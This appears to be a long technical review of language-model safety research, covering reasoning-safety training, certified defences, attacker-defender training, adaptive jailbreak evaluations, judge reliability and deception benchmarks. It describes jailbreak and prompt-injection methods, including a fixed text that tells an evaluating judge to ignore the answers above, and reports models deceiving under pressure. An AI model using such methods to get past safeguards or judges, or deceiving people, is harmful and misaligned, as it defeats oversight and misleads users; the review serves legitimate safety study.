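Peng and colleagues trained the distilled 8B and 14B models on 5,000 prompts, 3,000 of them mathematics problems. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without flawed openings, RECAP raised safety scores by an average of 12.3% on plain harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks. Helpfulness on harmless requests rose by 7.8%, and mathematics performance did not decline. The researchers also report that the model stayed safe under two adaptive attacks they designed to override its reasoning repeatedly. They compared RECAP with SafeChain and STAR-1, but not with STAIR or RealSafe-R1.

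#### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

In September 2026, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, proposed a measure of how often a model's reasoning and answer disagree about safety. For each harmful request, $r$ is 1 if the reasoning is safe and 0 if not, and $s$ is the same for the answer. The measure is the share of cases in which they differ:

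$$\text{DSAR} = P(r \neq s)$$

Reasoning counts as safe if at least one sentence identifies the harmful intent and uses it as a reason to refuse or change course, or if a judge model classifies the whole text as safe. When the reasoning and the answer differ in safety, the reasoning is usually the unsafe one.

"Deceptive" is a strong word for this, because the measure detects inconsistency, not intent to mislead. A low rate is not necessarily good either, since a model that is unsafe in both parts scores zero. When the researchers forced the distilled 14B model to begin its reasoning with misleading text, its mismatch rate on StrongReject stayed near 26%, even though the share of safe reasoning fell from 65.8% to 32.9%.

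Misleading openings raised the rate in the other four models. It rose from 23.6% to 28.8% for the distilled Llama-8B, and from 2.6% to 33.2% for a newer R1 model built on Qwen3-8B. The rate for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B stayed almost the same, at 0% and 1.6%.

Training by imitation made this weakness worse. With misleading openings, the Qwen3-8B model's mismatch rate rose from 33.2% to 45.3% after STAR-1 training and to 53.4% after SafeChain training. The researchers suggest that a model trained on fixed examples of good reasoning doesn't learn what to do once its own reasoning departs from them. RealSafe-R1 also relies on imitation and might have the same weakness, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test it or STAIR.

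Their own method, SARA, adds a reward for the reasoning. For a harmful request, the total is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{reasoning}}\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

$R_{\text{reasoning}}$ and $R_{\text{answer}}$ are safety scores between 0 and 1, $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the number of sentences before the model first recognises the harm and acts on it. If both safety scores are 1 and the model does so after five of 20 sentences, the reward is $0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.875$. If it never does, $k = N$ and the reward is only 0.5, even though the answer has the highest safety score. For harmless requests, the reward falls as the model refuses more.

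On Qwen3-8B with misleading openings, SARA reduced the mismatch rate to 14.7%, compared with 29.1% for a version of RECAP that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same 2,000 prompts. RECAP's answers were slightly safer, at 99.4% against 97.4%, so SARA's advantage was mainly in the reasoning. SARA also made the model more helpful on XSTest. Neither method fully protected against attacks on reasoning. Under one attack that the researchers had left out of training, only 52% to 56% of the SARA models' answers were safe.

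Zhou and colleagues attribute the mismatch to reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers. As evidence, they show that models' internal states distinguish harmful from harmless requests more sharply at the start of the answer than at the start of the reasoning. But two of the three models in that analysis are distilled models, which DeepSeek trained only to imitate text from R1, so the rewards could have affected them only indirectly, through that text.

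Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest RealSafe-R1 model had 32 billion. *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) applied reasoning-based safety training to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and described this as the first such training at that scale. The resulting model was about as safe overall as leading open and closed models, and its reasoning was significantly safer than theirs.

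## Adversarial training and guaranteed bounds for language models

STAIR and RealSafe-R1 learned from fixed collections of jailbreak prompts, and most of their tests used older attacks. Image researchers had two more demanding approaches: adversarial training on newly generated attacks, and certification, a proof that no attack within a set limit on changes to the input can succeed. Researchers at Tsinghua tried certification on text, and a team led from Sea AI Lab tried a form of adversarial training.

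### Bounding robustness from above and below

A model's worst-case robustness is the share of harmful requests on which no allowed attack succeeds. Nobody can measure it directly because there are too many possible inputs to try. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), including Dong and Zhu, instead find upper and lower bounds. An attack gives an upper bound, since if it succeeds on 90% of requests, at most 10% can be robust. A proof gives a lower bound.

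For the upper bound, the researchers strengthened an attack that Jia, Pang, Du and others had published in 2024. The attack adds 20 tokens to a harmful request, searching for those most likely to make the model comply. The most important change was to run the search against the whole defended system. On Llama-3-8B with a perplexity filter, this succeeded 88.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% when the search ignored the filter. Athalye and Carlini had used the same idea in 2018 to break the Tsinghua group's image denoiser. Using gradients, the basis of the image attacks, lowered the success rate to 42.7%.

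The table shows how often Llama-3-8B still refused when given 50 harmful requests. In the middle column, the attacker prepared the added tokens on the undefended model. In the last column, the attacker searched against the complete system.

| Defence | Refusals, attacker ignores the defence | Refusals, attacker targets the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0% |
| In-context defence | 100% | 0% |
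| Self-Reminder | 98% | 0% |
| PAT, a safety prompt tuned against attacks | 100% | 0% |
| Random masking of tokens | 100% | 80% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 100% | 82% |

A script counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so the zeros mean that the model stopped refusing, not that every answer was harmful.

Chen and colleagues argue that the two random defences are much less robust than they look. Randomness makes the search for attacks noisy, so it misses attacks that exist. A person can easily find one. Adding "do not answer this question" to a harmful request led a safety detector with random masking to classify the request as safe. An upper bound of 80% is therefore not very informative about these defences, and a lower bound is needed too.

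### A worked example of random smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a model's prediction on an input with its average prediction over many noisy copies of it. With images, the noise is a small random shift in every pixel value. With text, one option is to mask each token with probability $q$.

Chen and colleagues smooth a safety detector, a model that labels requests as harmful (1) or harmless (0). Let $f(z)$ be its label for a noisy copy $z$ of the request $x$. The smoothed score is the share of noisy copies that the detector labels harmful:

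$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}[f(z)]$$

The system blocks the request if this score reaches a threshold $\tau$.

Suppose an attacker replaces $d$ tokens, which turns $x$ into $x'$. With probability $q^d$, the masks happen to cover all $d$ replaced tokens. Such a copy contains no trace of the attack, so the detector labels it exactly as it would have labelled a copy of the original. The other copies make up a share $1-q^d$ of the total. The proof assumes the worst about them, namely that the detector called them all harmful before the attack and calls none of them harmful afterwards. This gives

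$$g(x') \ge g(x) - (1 - q^d)$$

Take $q = 0.25$ and a harmful request that the detector recognises in 99% of noisy copies.

| Tokens replaced | Chance that masks cover them all | Guaranteed score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 1.56% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 0.39% | None |

The score cannot fall below 0.56%, whichever three tokens the attacker replaces and however long the search takes. This guarantee does not extend to four replacements.

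The guarantee is useful only if the threshold is very low. At a threshold of 50%, it would not cover even one replaced token. For images with Gaussian noise, a score of 99% and the same threshold give a guarantee that extends to 2.33 times the standard deviation of the noise. The guarantee is much weaker for text because two texts share only the copies in which masks hide every difference, whereas the noisy versions of two similar images overlap heavily.

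This is also why the researchers certify a detector instead of the chat model. The same calculation applied to the chat model's answers would guarantee a safe answer at least 0.56% of the time, which is too low to be useful.

For other kinds of noise, the paper treats the proof as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items under a weight limit. Each possible noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original request and whose value is its probability under the attacked one. The proof adds items, starting with the lowest ratio of value to weight, until their weights total the known score $g(x)$. Their total value is then the lowest possible $g(x')$. No method can prove a better bound if the score on the original request is all that is known about the detector.

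### What the guarantee covers

The researchers certified detectors on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, using a million noisy copies of each. Each copy passed through another model, meant to restore the damaged text, before the detector classified it. With random token replacement, the GPT-4o detector withstood 2.02 replaced tokens on average and the Llama-3-8B detector 1.54. In a separate test, where the attacker could change only the end of the request and some padding after it, the Llama-3-8B detector withstood 6.41 replacements.

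A guarantee of two tokens is close to the useful limit for short requests, which stop being harmful after a few changes. The researchers judged by hand that an average of 2.12 tokens could change before a request lost its harmful meaning. The guarantee fell further behind this human estimate on longer texts. When they repeated each request five times, the estimate rose to 14.60, while the certified number for Llama-3-8B reached only 6.62.

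A larger certified number isn't always better. When GPT-4o restored the masked text, the average certified number rose to 2.76, above the human estimate. GPT-4o could apparently reconstruct a harmful request from context even after the words that made it harmful were masked, so the guarantee may partly apply to false alarms.

All these results depend on a threshold of 0.0046%, which means the system blocks a request when about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful. The researchers chose this value because the detector flagged none of the 100,000 noisy copies of each harmless calibration prompt. They had no separate set of harmless prompts to confirm it. In a sensitivity check with masking, raising the threshold to 1% reduced the average from 1.64 tokens to 0.89, and raising it to 10% reduced the average to zero.

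The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The full set of proofs took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. A working system would also need tens of thousands of noisy copies of every message to detect such a rare signal. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify heavy computation as a general problem, because defences that avoid retraining the model often need several extra model runs per query.

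### Are such guarantees worth having?

Guarantees matter because a defence that survives every known attack may still fail against the next one. The random defences above show that a defence can seem robust only because the search for an attack failed. A proof also holds against attackers who know everything about the system. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the approach to commercial models, because its smoothing method requires only sending prompts and reading answers.

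The original guarantee for SmoothLLM assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least $k$ of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It therefore assumes only that a jailbreak with at least $k$ changed characters fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This is more realistic, but the value of $\varepsilon$ comes from measurements of known attacks, so the guarantee may not hold for new ones.

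The guarantee by Chen and colleagues is also limited to attacks that replace a few tokens. It doesn't cover attacks that insert or delete tokens. It also doesn't cover PAIR, which rewrites the entire request, or the few-example attack, which adds whole dialogues. When Chen and colleagues tested an attack with five harmful example dialogues, the open model Vicuna refused 66% of requests with no defence, but only 30% with random masking and 16% with random replacement.

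The token limit can also allow edits that change a request's meaning. Changing "hack into a network" to "log into a network" replaces only one word but makes the request harmless, so the correct label changes too. The usual limits on pixel changes in images avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that counting tokens is a poor way to measure changes in meaning and suggest that future proofs use a measure that reflects meaning better.

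Later work has not settled the matter. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) still measures attacks by the number of tokens edited. It describes the same trade-off as the masking example, in which a detector given fewer tokens is less likely to receive the attacker's edits but also less able to recognise a harmful request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audits six defences that work on the input, using attacks that rephrase a request and so fall outside the conditions of the proofs. For now the objection seems stronger than the case for guarantees as protection, because the proofs don't cover the easiest practical attacks. The proofs are more useful as a check on inflated test results.

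### Smoothing the weights

Many of the same researchers applied random smoothing to a model's weights to try to explain why a little fine-tuning can undo safety training. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of several models in different directions and measured how the models' abilities changed.

Changing the model's weights in a random direction had almost no effect at first, but beyond a certain distance the model quickly lost its abilities. The researchers call the flat region a basin, and found that larger models have wider ones. In the worst direction, which they found by optimisation, even a small change destroyed all the model's abilities. Image classifiers are similar in that random noise rarely fools them, but a deliberately chosen change of the same size does.

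Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Further training on data like its original data left Qwen2.5-7B's refusals intact within the basin. After ten steps on harmful data, the model began answers with "Sure, here is" and its refusals collapsed, though its mathematics and coding held up. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response.

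The paper then proves a limit on the damage. If a benchmark score averages $p$ when random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the weights, then after fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance $D$, the noisy model scores at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bound holds for any fine-tuning data, including harmful data, but it covers very little movement. For Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, the researchers give $\sigma = 0.003$ and $p = 0.9$. The guaranteed score then falls to 50% at a distance of about 0.0038. Changing just 16 of the model's 7 billion weights by 0.001 each would exceed that.

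The connection to jailbreaks is looser still. Replacing a token changes the output of the model's first layer, and changing that layer's weights could have the same effect. A model that tolerates changed weights should therefore tolerate some changed tokens. Chen and colleagues call this analysis heuristic. It mainly covers swaps between near-identical tokens, such as a word with and without a leading space, so it provides little evidence about realistic jailbreaks.

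The researchers also tried to widen the basin by adding random noise to the weights during training. On a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters, the noise reduced how much the model forgot during later fine-tuning. They have not shown that the method works at the scale of current models.

### Attacker and defender models that take turns

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) applied a form of adversarial training to jailbreaks. The team, led from Sea AI Lab, included Du and Pang. They set two language models against each other, an attacker that generates new jailbreaks and a defender that learns to refuse them. The defender started as a model already hardened with Circuit Breakers, which alters a model's internal representations to prevent harmful answers.

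1. GPT-4o reads ten research papers on jailbreaks and lists their strategies.
2. The attacker, a distilled R1 model with 32 billion parameters, uses these strategies to write prompts for 4,000 harmful requests. Two other models judge whether the defender's answers are unsafe.
3. The attacker analyses its failures, proposes new strategies and tries again. The researchers fine-tune it on its successes halfway through and at the end. This phase stops after five passes, or once the attacker has succeeded on 95% of the requests.
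4. The defender trains on the successful prompts, with refusals as the correct answers, and on 20,000 ordinary conversations to keep it useful. The next round then begins.

The researchers ran two rounds. They tested each pair of models on 100 new requests, with eight prompts per request, and counted a request as a success if any of the eight worked.

| Stage | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Start | 55% |
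| Round 1, after training the attacker | 73% |
| Round 1, after training the defender | 4% |
| Round 2, after training the attacker | 9% |
| Round 2, after training the defender | 7% |

Fictional scenarios and role-play made up about a quarter of the attacker's successful strategies in the first round but less than 5% in the second, when technical language and hypothetical questions largely replaced them. The attacker's reasoning ability also mattered, as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter chat model in the same role succeeded only 8% of the time after one round.

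This loop resembles the min-max problem from image research, but the search for attacks is much looser. An image attack follows a gradient within a fixed limit on changes to the image, while this attacker tries strategies in words and learns from a yes-or-no verdict. Image training also generates new attacks for every batch, whereas this defender received new attacks only twice. Each time, the researchers retrained the original defender on the successful attacks they had collected, instead of continuing from the latest version, so that it would forget less.

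*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points to a further difference. In the min-max problem, the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss. But a chat model must also stay helpful, so their aims are not perfectly opposed.

The low final rate could reflect a weak attacker as well as a strong defender. The attacker's success rate against LAT, another hardened model that took no part in the training, rose from 39% to 57% in the first round, but only to 60% in the second. The last two figures in the table also differ by just two requests out of 100.

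A better test is an attack that neither model had seen. One such attack, which adapts to its target, succeeded 100% of the time against the original defender, 96% after the first round and 38% after the second. But these figures come from a rule-based check, and a judge model had rated the original defender as already resisting most of these attacks, so the real improvement may be smaller.

The average score on eleven general tests barely changed, from 56.2% before training to 56.3% after it. Scores fell from 75.4% to 68.5% in school mathematics and from 60.1% to 54.1% in following instructions, but gains in coding and in detecting hate speech offset these losses. The researchers also put XSTest into the training data to prevent over-refusal, so that benchmark is no longer an independent test of it.

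### Independent tests with adaptive attacks

Most defences that train on known attacks have done badly in outside tests. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including Circuit Breakers, the starting point for the Sea AI Lab defender. The table gives their results for jailbreaks and prompt injections together. The benchmarks differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

| Kind of defence | Name | Success of adaptive attacks |
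|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
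| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Only 2% of attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign in a fixed test. Data Sentinel had been trained with a min-max objective, so such training does not guarantee much by itself. More than 500 people took part in a contest to break the defences. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded in every case.

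Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image research, where training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect classifiers against new ones. Only methods that optimised attacks during training gave meaningful robustness, and only against that kind of attack. The Sea AI Lab method partly meets this condition, because its attacker responds to the defender. Nasr and colleagues did not test the retrained defenders, so it is unknown how they would have done.

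*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a separate study in which attacks on the released Circuit Breakers models also succeeded 100% of the time. It treats adaptive testing as necessary for any credible safety claim. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (November 2026) still described defences that score well on fixed benchmarks but fail once attackers adapt.

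Newer versions of the attacker-defender loop do better. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter defender became more robust training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker than against one its own size. This supports the suspicion that a weak attacker limits what the defender can learn.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, automated more of the process. In each round, their system attacks the current model with several methods, tries different ways of training on the successful attacks, and keeps the safest result that doesn't lose too much usefulness. They tested four models against X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack not used in training, and its average success rate fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. Against the commercial and open frontier models in the same comparison, its success rate ranged from 56.7%, for GPT-5.6 Luna, to 84.9%. The drop is good evidence that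 repeated training can carry over to new attacks, though nearly a third of the attacks still worked.

OpenAI now uses the approach in its products. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, an internal model that specialises in prompt injection. OpenAI used about as much computation for GPT-Red as for some of its largest post-training runs, and reports a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is still weak at multi-turn attacks and limited with image-based ones, so training against it may offer little protection against either.

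## How safety is measured: pixel budgets, judged answers and benchmarks

Scoring a jailbreak takes judgement, but scoring an attack on an image classifier only takes counting. In their 2019 image benchmark, Dong and colleagues define accuracy under attack as

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(C(x_i^{adv}) = y_i\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test images, $C(x_i^{adv})$ is the classifier's label for the $i$-th image after the attack, and $y_i$ is the correct label. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still describes accuracy at a fixed budget as the standard measure for images, though it recommends plotting accuracy over a range of budgets, as the Tsinghua benchmark did.

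The image benchmark also defines the success rate of an untargeted attack, which counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and the attack makes it mislabel 45 of those, the success rate is 50%. Jailbreak success rates usually cover all the harmful requests in a test, so a request that the model would have answered without the attack still counts as a success.

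### Four ways to score an answer

Researchers at Tsinghua and Sea AI Lab have scored text in four main ways:

- **Exact match.** The answer counts only if it contains a target sentence word for word, as in the main results of the infection study.
- **Refusal phrases.** A script looks for wording such as "I cannot" and counts any answer without it as a successful jailbreak.
- **A judge model.** Another language model reads the answer and gives a verdict.
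- **A graded score.** A judge model rates the answer on a scale. STAIR and RealSafe-R1 both used StrongReject, which works this way.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) gives the judge three questions. Did the model refuse ($r$ = 1 for yes, 0 for no)? How convincing was the answer, from 1 to 5 ($c$)? How specific was it, from 1 to 5 ($s$)? The score rescales the two ratings and sets refusals to zero:

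$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

A judge that hesitates between two ratings must choose the higher one, so the method leans towards calling answers harmful.

These methods can give conflicting results. Suppose a bakery trains its AI assistant to keep a lemon cake recipe secret. An attacker wants the assistant to write "Sure, here is the secret lemon cake recipe", but it answers, "Sure, here's the recipe! Mix everything together, bake until golden and enjoy."

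| Scoring method | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Attack failed | The wording differs from the target sentence |
| Refusal phrases | Attack succeeded | The answer contains no refusal |
| Judge that accepts any relevant help | Attack probably succeeded | The assistant was willing and stayed on the subject |
| Judge that requires a reasonably complete answer | Attack probably failed | The ingredients and quantities are missing |
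| StrongReject, with $c = 2$ and $s = 1$ | 0.125 out of 1 | The assistant complied but gave almost nothing useful |

Nobody could bake the cake from this answer, so the phrase check is wrong. It can also make the opposite mistake. If the assistant wrote "I'm sorry your last cake sank" and then gave the full recipe, the script could count the reply as a refusal.

Averaging graded scores hides how harm is distributed across answers. An average of 0.125 could mean that every answer was as vague as this one, or that one answer in eight gave the whole recipe. STAIR's final goodness score of 0.88, which corresponds to an average harm of 0.12, is ambiguous in the same way.

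### How often automatic judges agree with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic evaluators with human labels on two sets of answers. On the first set, which has 400 answers, including refusals, StrongReject agreed with the human labels 89.5% of the time, and JADES, the best evaluator, 92.3%. JADES splits a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the answer deals with each. If the request were for a cake recipe, the questions might cover the ingredients, the quantities and the baking time.

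The second set is harder because it leaves out refusals. People judged 73 of its 330 answers to be successful jailbreaks, so an evaluator that labeled every answer a failure would be 78% accurate. StrongReject's accuracy was 93.0%. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the answers it labeled successful actually were.

Mu's figures imply that this judge counted about 30 failures as successes and missed about 18 real successes. Because these errors partly cancel out, the judge would report an attack success rate of about 26%, close to the true 22%, despite misjudging nearly 50 answers. A ranking of attacks could still be wrong if the judge's mistakes favoured one kind of attack.

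The results suggest that breaking a judgement into parts helps, but they don't give an error rate for the STAIR or RealSafe-R1 results, because Mu ran StrongReject with a different judge model and on answers from older models. The teams behind JADES and another evaluator, JailMeter, also created the two sets of answers, so the sets may favour those teams' own definitions of success.

### MultiTrust: five properties instead of one

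The image benchmark tested classifiers only for robustness. *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 vision-language models, four of them proprietary, for five properties. It has 32 tasks and about 23,000 pairs of images and text. Yichi Zhang and Dong led the project, and Su and Zhu were co-authors. The table gives one task for each property.

| Property | Example task | Measure |
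|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Answer questions about optical illusions | Accuracy |
| Safety | Refuse a harmful request written inside an image | Refusal rate and attack success rate |
| Robustness | Describe an image after a transfer attack | Accuracy |
| Fairness | Judge people's professional competence from photographs | Statistical test for differences between groups |
| Privacy | Withhold personal details from earlier in the conversation | Refusal rate |

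Scripts score the tasks with fixed answers, while GPT-4 and smaller classifiers score most of the open-ended ones. On a sample of answers, GPT-4's ratings had a 0.91 correlation with human ratings.

Most models described simple objects correctly more than 90% of the time, but less than 20% of the time after an untargeted attack, which shows that they share the vulnerability of image classifiers. CogVLM and InternVL-Chat were more robust, probably because their large, unusual vision encoders differ from the surrogate models used to craft the attack. Zhang and colleagues note that this protection can disappear once an attacker includes those encoders among the surrogates.

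Some other failures needed no optimised attack. Putting a harmful request into an image as plain text jailbroke LLaVA-1.5 in 80% of cases. Adding even an unrelated picture to a text task could make a model behave worse. In one privacy test, a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2 always refused to reveal personal information when given only text. It refused 67% of the time with an irrelevant image and 24% of the time with a relevant one.

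The benchmark results also suggest that training a language model to use images can damage its safety training. MiniGPT-4 leaves Llama 2's weights unchanged, whereas mPLUG-Owl2 trains them further. In one test with jailbreak prompts inside images, MiniGPT-4 refused 79.5% of requests and mPLUG-Owl2 refused 14.5%. However, mPLUG-Owl2 recognised risky uses of objects more accurately (81% against 43%). The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

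Measuring five properties gives a fuller picture, but the results no longer fit on one scale. Most of the benchmark's ten sub-categories correlated only weakly with one another, so an overall average depends on how much weight each one gets. Some individual measures also have problems. The competence task, for example, counts a higher p-value as fairer. The p-value is the probability of seeing group differences at least this large if the model treated the groups alike. With more photographs, the same amount of bias would produce a lower p-value and so a worse score.

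MultiTrust also differs from the image benchmark in that most of its tasks use the same prepared inputs for every model, whereas an image attack searches for the worst change within a budget. A good score therefore shows how a model handles those inputs, but an attacker who adapts to the model might make it fail much more often.

An extended version, *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers 30 models and tests eight ways of improving them. None helped on every property. Methods for reducing made-up content did little for safety, and training on refusals often made models less helpful.

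The researchers then built their own method, which combines an adversarially trained vision encoder with safety examples rewritten as chains of thought, much like STAIR's first stage. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's overall score from 48.45 to 69.66 out of 100, above the 66.29 of the best open model they had tested. They designed the method after studying results on this benchmark, so a test on different tasks would be stronger evidence.

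### Video models that look safe because they are weak

*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which Dong and Jun Zhu co-wrote, applied the approach to text-to-video generators. It tested four models with 4,400 prompts covering 12 kinds of risk. GPT-4 judged one frame per second, and 60 volunteers watched the full videos. The correlation between GPT-4's and the volunteers' judgments ranged from 0.60 for disturbing content to 0.89 for sequences whose frames look harmless individually but not together.

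Pika produced unsafe videos of that last kind for 81% of prompts, according to GPT-4, compared with 10% or less for the other three models. The others had lower rates because they could not generate the complicated changes over time that the prompts described, not because they were better protected. A low rate of harmful output can therefore reflect inability, and a more capable version of the same model could score worse.

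By 2026 such tests also covered generators that take a starting image as well as text. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tests five of these models on 392 pairs, each with a prompt and a first frame.

### DeceptionBench: testing whether a model will mislead

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *DeceptionBench*, moved further from the image work by testing 14 language models for deception, which they define as producing misleading output on purpose to achieve a goal. Dong and Yichi Zhang were again among the authors. (A separate benchmark with the same name, in *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025), has 180 scenarios.)

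The benchmark has 150 scenarios, 30 each from the economy, healthcare, education, social interaction and entertainment. In one, a salesperson has to decide whether to hide a product's defect. The model either plays a character with its own interests or assists a user who has something to gain. The researchers test it at three levels:

1. The scenario appears on its own.
2. The prompt adds a reward for deceiving or a threat if the model doesn't.
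3. A second language model reads each honest answer, works out why the attempt failed and rewrites the prompt. It continues until the tested model deceives or the researchers' limit on attempts runs out.

The model writes its thoughts and its response in separate fields, and GPT-4o labels each as honest or deceptive. The table gives the share of deceptive responses for six of the models.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2, threat | Level 2, reward | Level 3, threat | Level 3, reward |
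|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 30.7% | 31.0% | 28.7% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.3% | 56.0% | 52.4% | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3% | 41.0% | 29.0% | 86.9% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 66.0% | 77.0% | 78.7% | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.7% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that deception escalates over long conversations, but their design can't separate escalation from the effect of repeated attempts. A model that deceived 30% of the time on each independent try would deceive at least once in five tries 83% of the time, even without escalation. Level 3 is better understood as an adaptive attack. Seen that way, the Claude result is impressive, because a helper that kept rewriting the prompt almost never succeeded.

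The reasoning models deceived more often than most of the other models. The researchers take this as a sign that reasoning ability doesn't make a model honest. Weak safety training could also explain it, since the distilled DeepSeek models complied with many openly harmful requests before RealSafe-R1 retrained them.

A third claim is that models often reason honestly but then deceive. The overall rates for thoughts and responses never differ by more than four percentage points, although mismatches in opposite directions could cancel out in those totals. The model also wrote its "thoughts" because the prompt asked for them, so they may not reveal how it reached its answer.

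*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, a 2026 conference paper, makes a more basic objection to this kind of study. Researchers usually induce the deception themselves by giving the model a hidden goal through a prompt or training, so the results may not reflect ordinary conversations. The paper proposes testing models on harmless questions instead. Its objection applies to much of DeceptionBench, where the model often plays a character with a motive to lie. The benchmark is still useful for measuring whether a model will help someone who wants to mislead others.

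All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Newer benchmarks test more specialised work. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) uses 720 software-development cases in Chinese and English, with neutral, reward and pressure conditions. It distinguishes between models that present impossible requirements as achievable and models that help a user falsify information. It tested seven models on tasks that resemble current development work, and deception was substantial even under neutral conditions. Reminding the models to behave responsibly reduced deception but didn't eliminate it. *DecepEval* (2026) tests agents on tasks that include coding in isolated workspaces, and volunteers check the records of what the agents did.

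### A fixed answer that beat the judges

In DeceptionBench, one of the benchmarks that checks its judge model, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 97.1% of 420 records. That is reassuring, but the records contained answers that weren't designed to fool the judge, so the check doesn't show how well GPT-4o would handle answers that were. An image classifier can likewise score well on ordinary photographs and fail on adversarial ones.

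Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested judges under attack. The work came from Sea AI Lab and Singapore Management University. Xiaosen Zheng, first author of the few-example jailbreak, led it as an intern at the lab. The researchers built a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. A human judge would never prefer that text to a real answer.

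Their main target was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. The attacker could send queries to the judge but could not see its weights or the test instructions. Texts that praised themselves or told the judge to pick them won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful text exploited the form in which the judge receives the two answers:

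1. It imitates the end of its own answer field and tells the judge to ignore the answers above.
2. It adds a fake instruction, "Output nothing", followed by two empty answers.
3. The judge now appears to be comparing two identical answers. It tends to prefer the first, which carries the null model's label.

The researchers designed the text to work in either position, because AlpacaEval can swap the order of the answers. They then used random search to find a string of gibberish to put in front of the text. The search used public instructions from another dataset, so the string's success on AlpacaEval was a form of transfer. The table compares the results with the best verified scores of real models before October 2024.

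| Benchmark | Best verified model | Fixed text | Fixed text with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate adjusted for length) | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench (score from 1 to 10) | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

AlpacaEval adjusts win rates for length because judges tend to favour long answers. The adjustment raised the cheat's win rate by almost ten points, from 76.9%, because its fixed text is short.

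This attack applies the adversarial method from the earlier image research to the model that judges the answers. The submitted answer is the adversarial input, and there is no limit on how strange it can be. The attack is also a prompt injection, because the judge follows instructions hidden in the answer it was supposed to assess.

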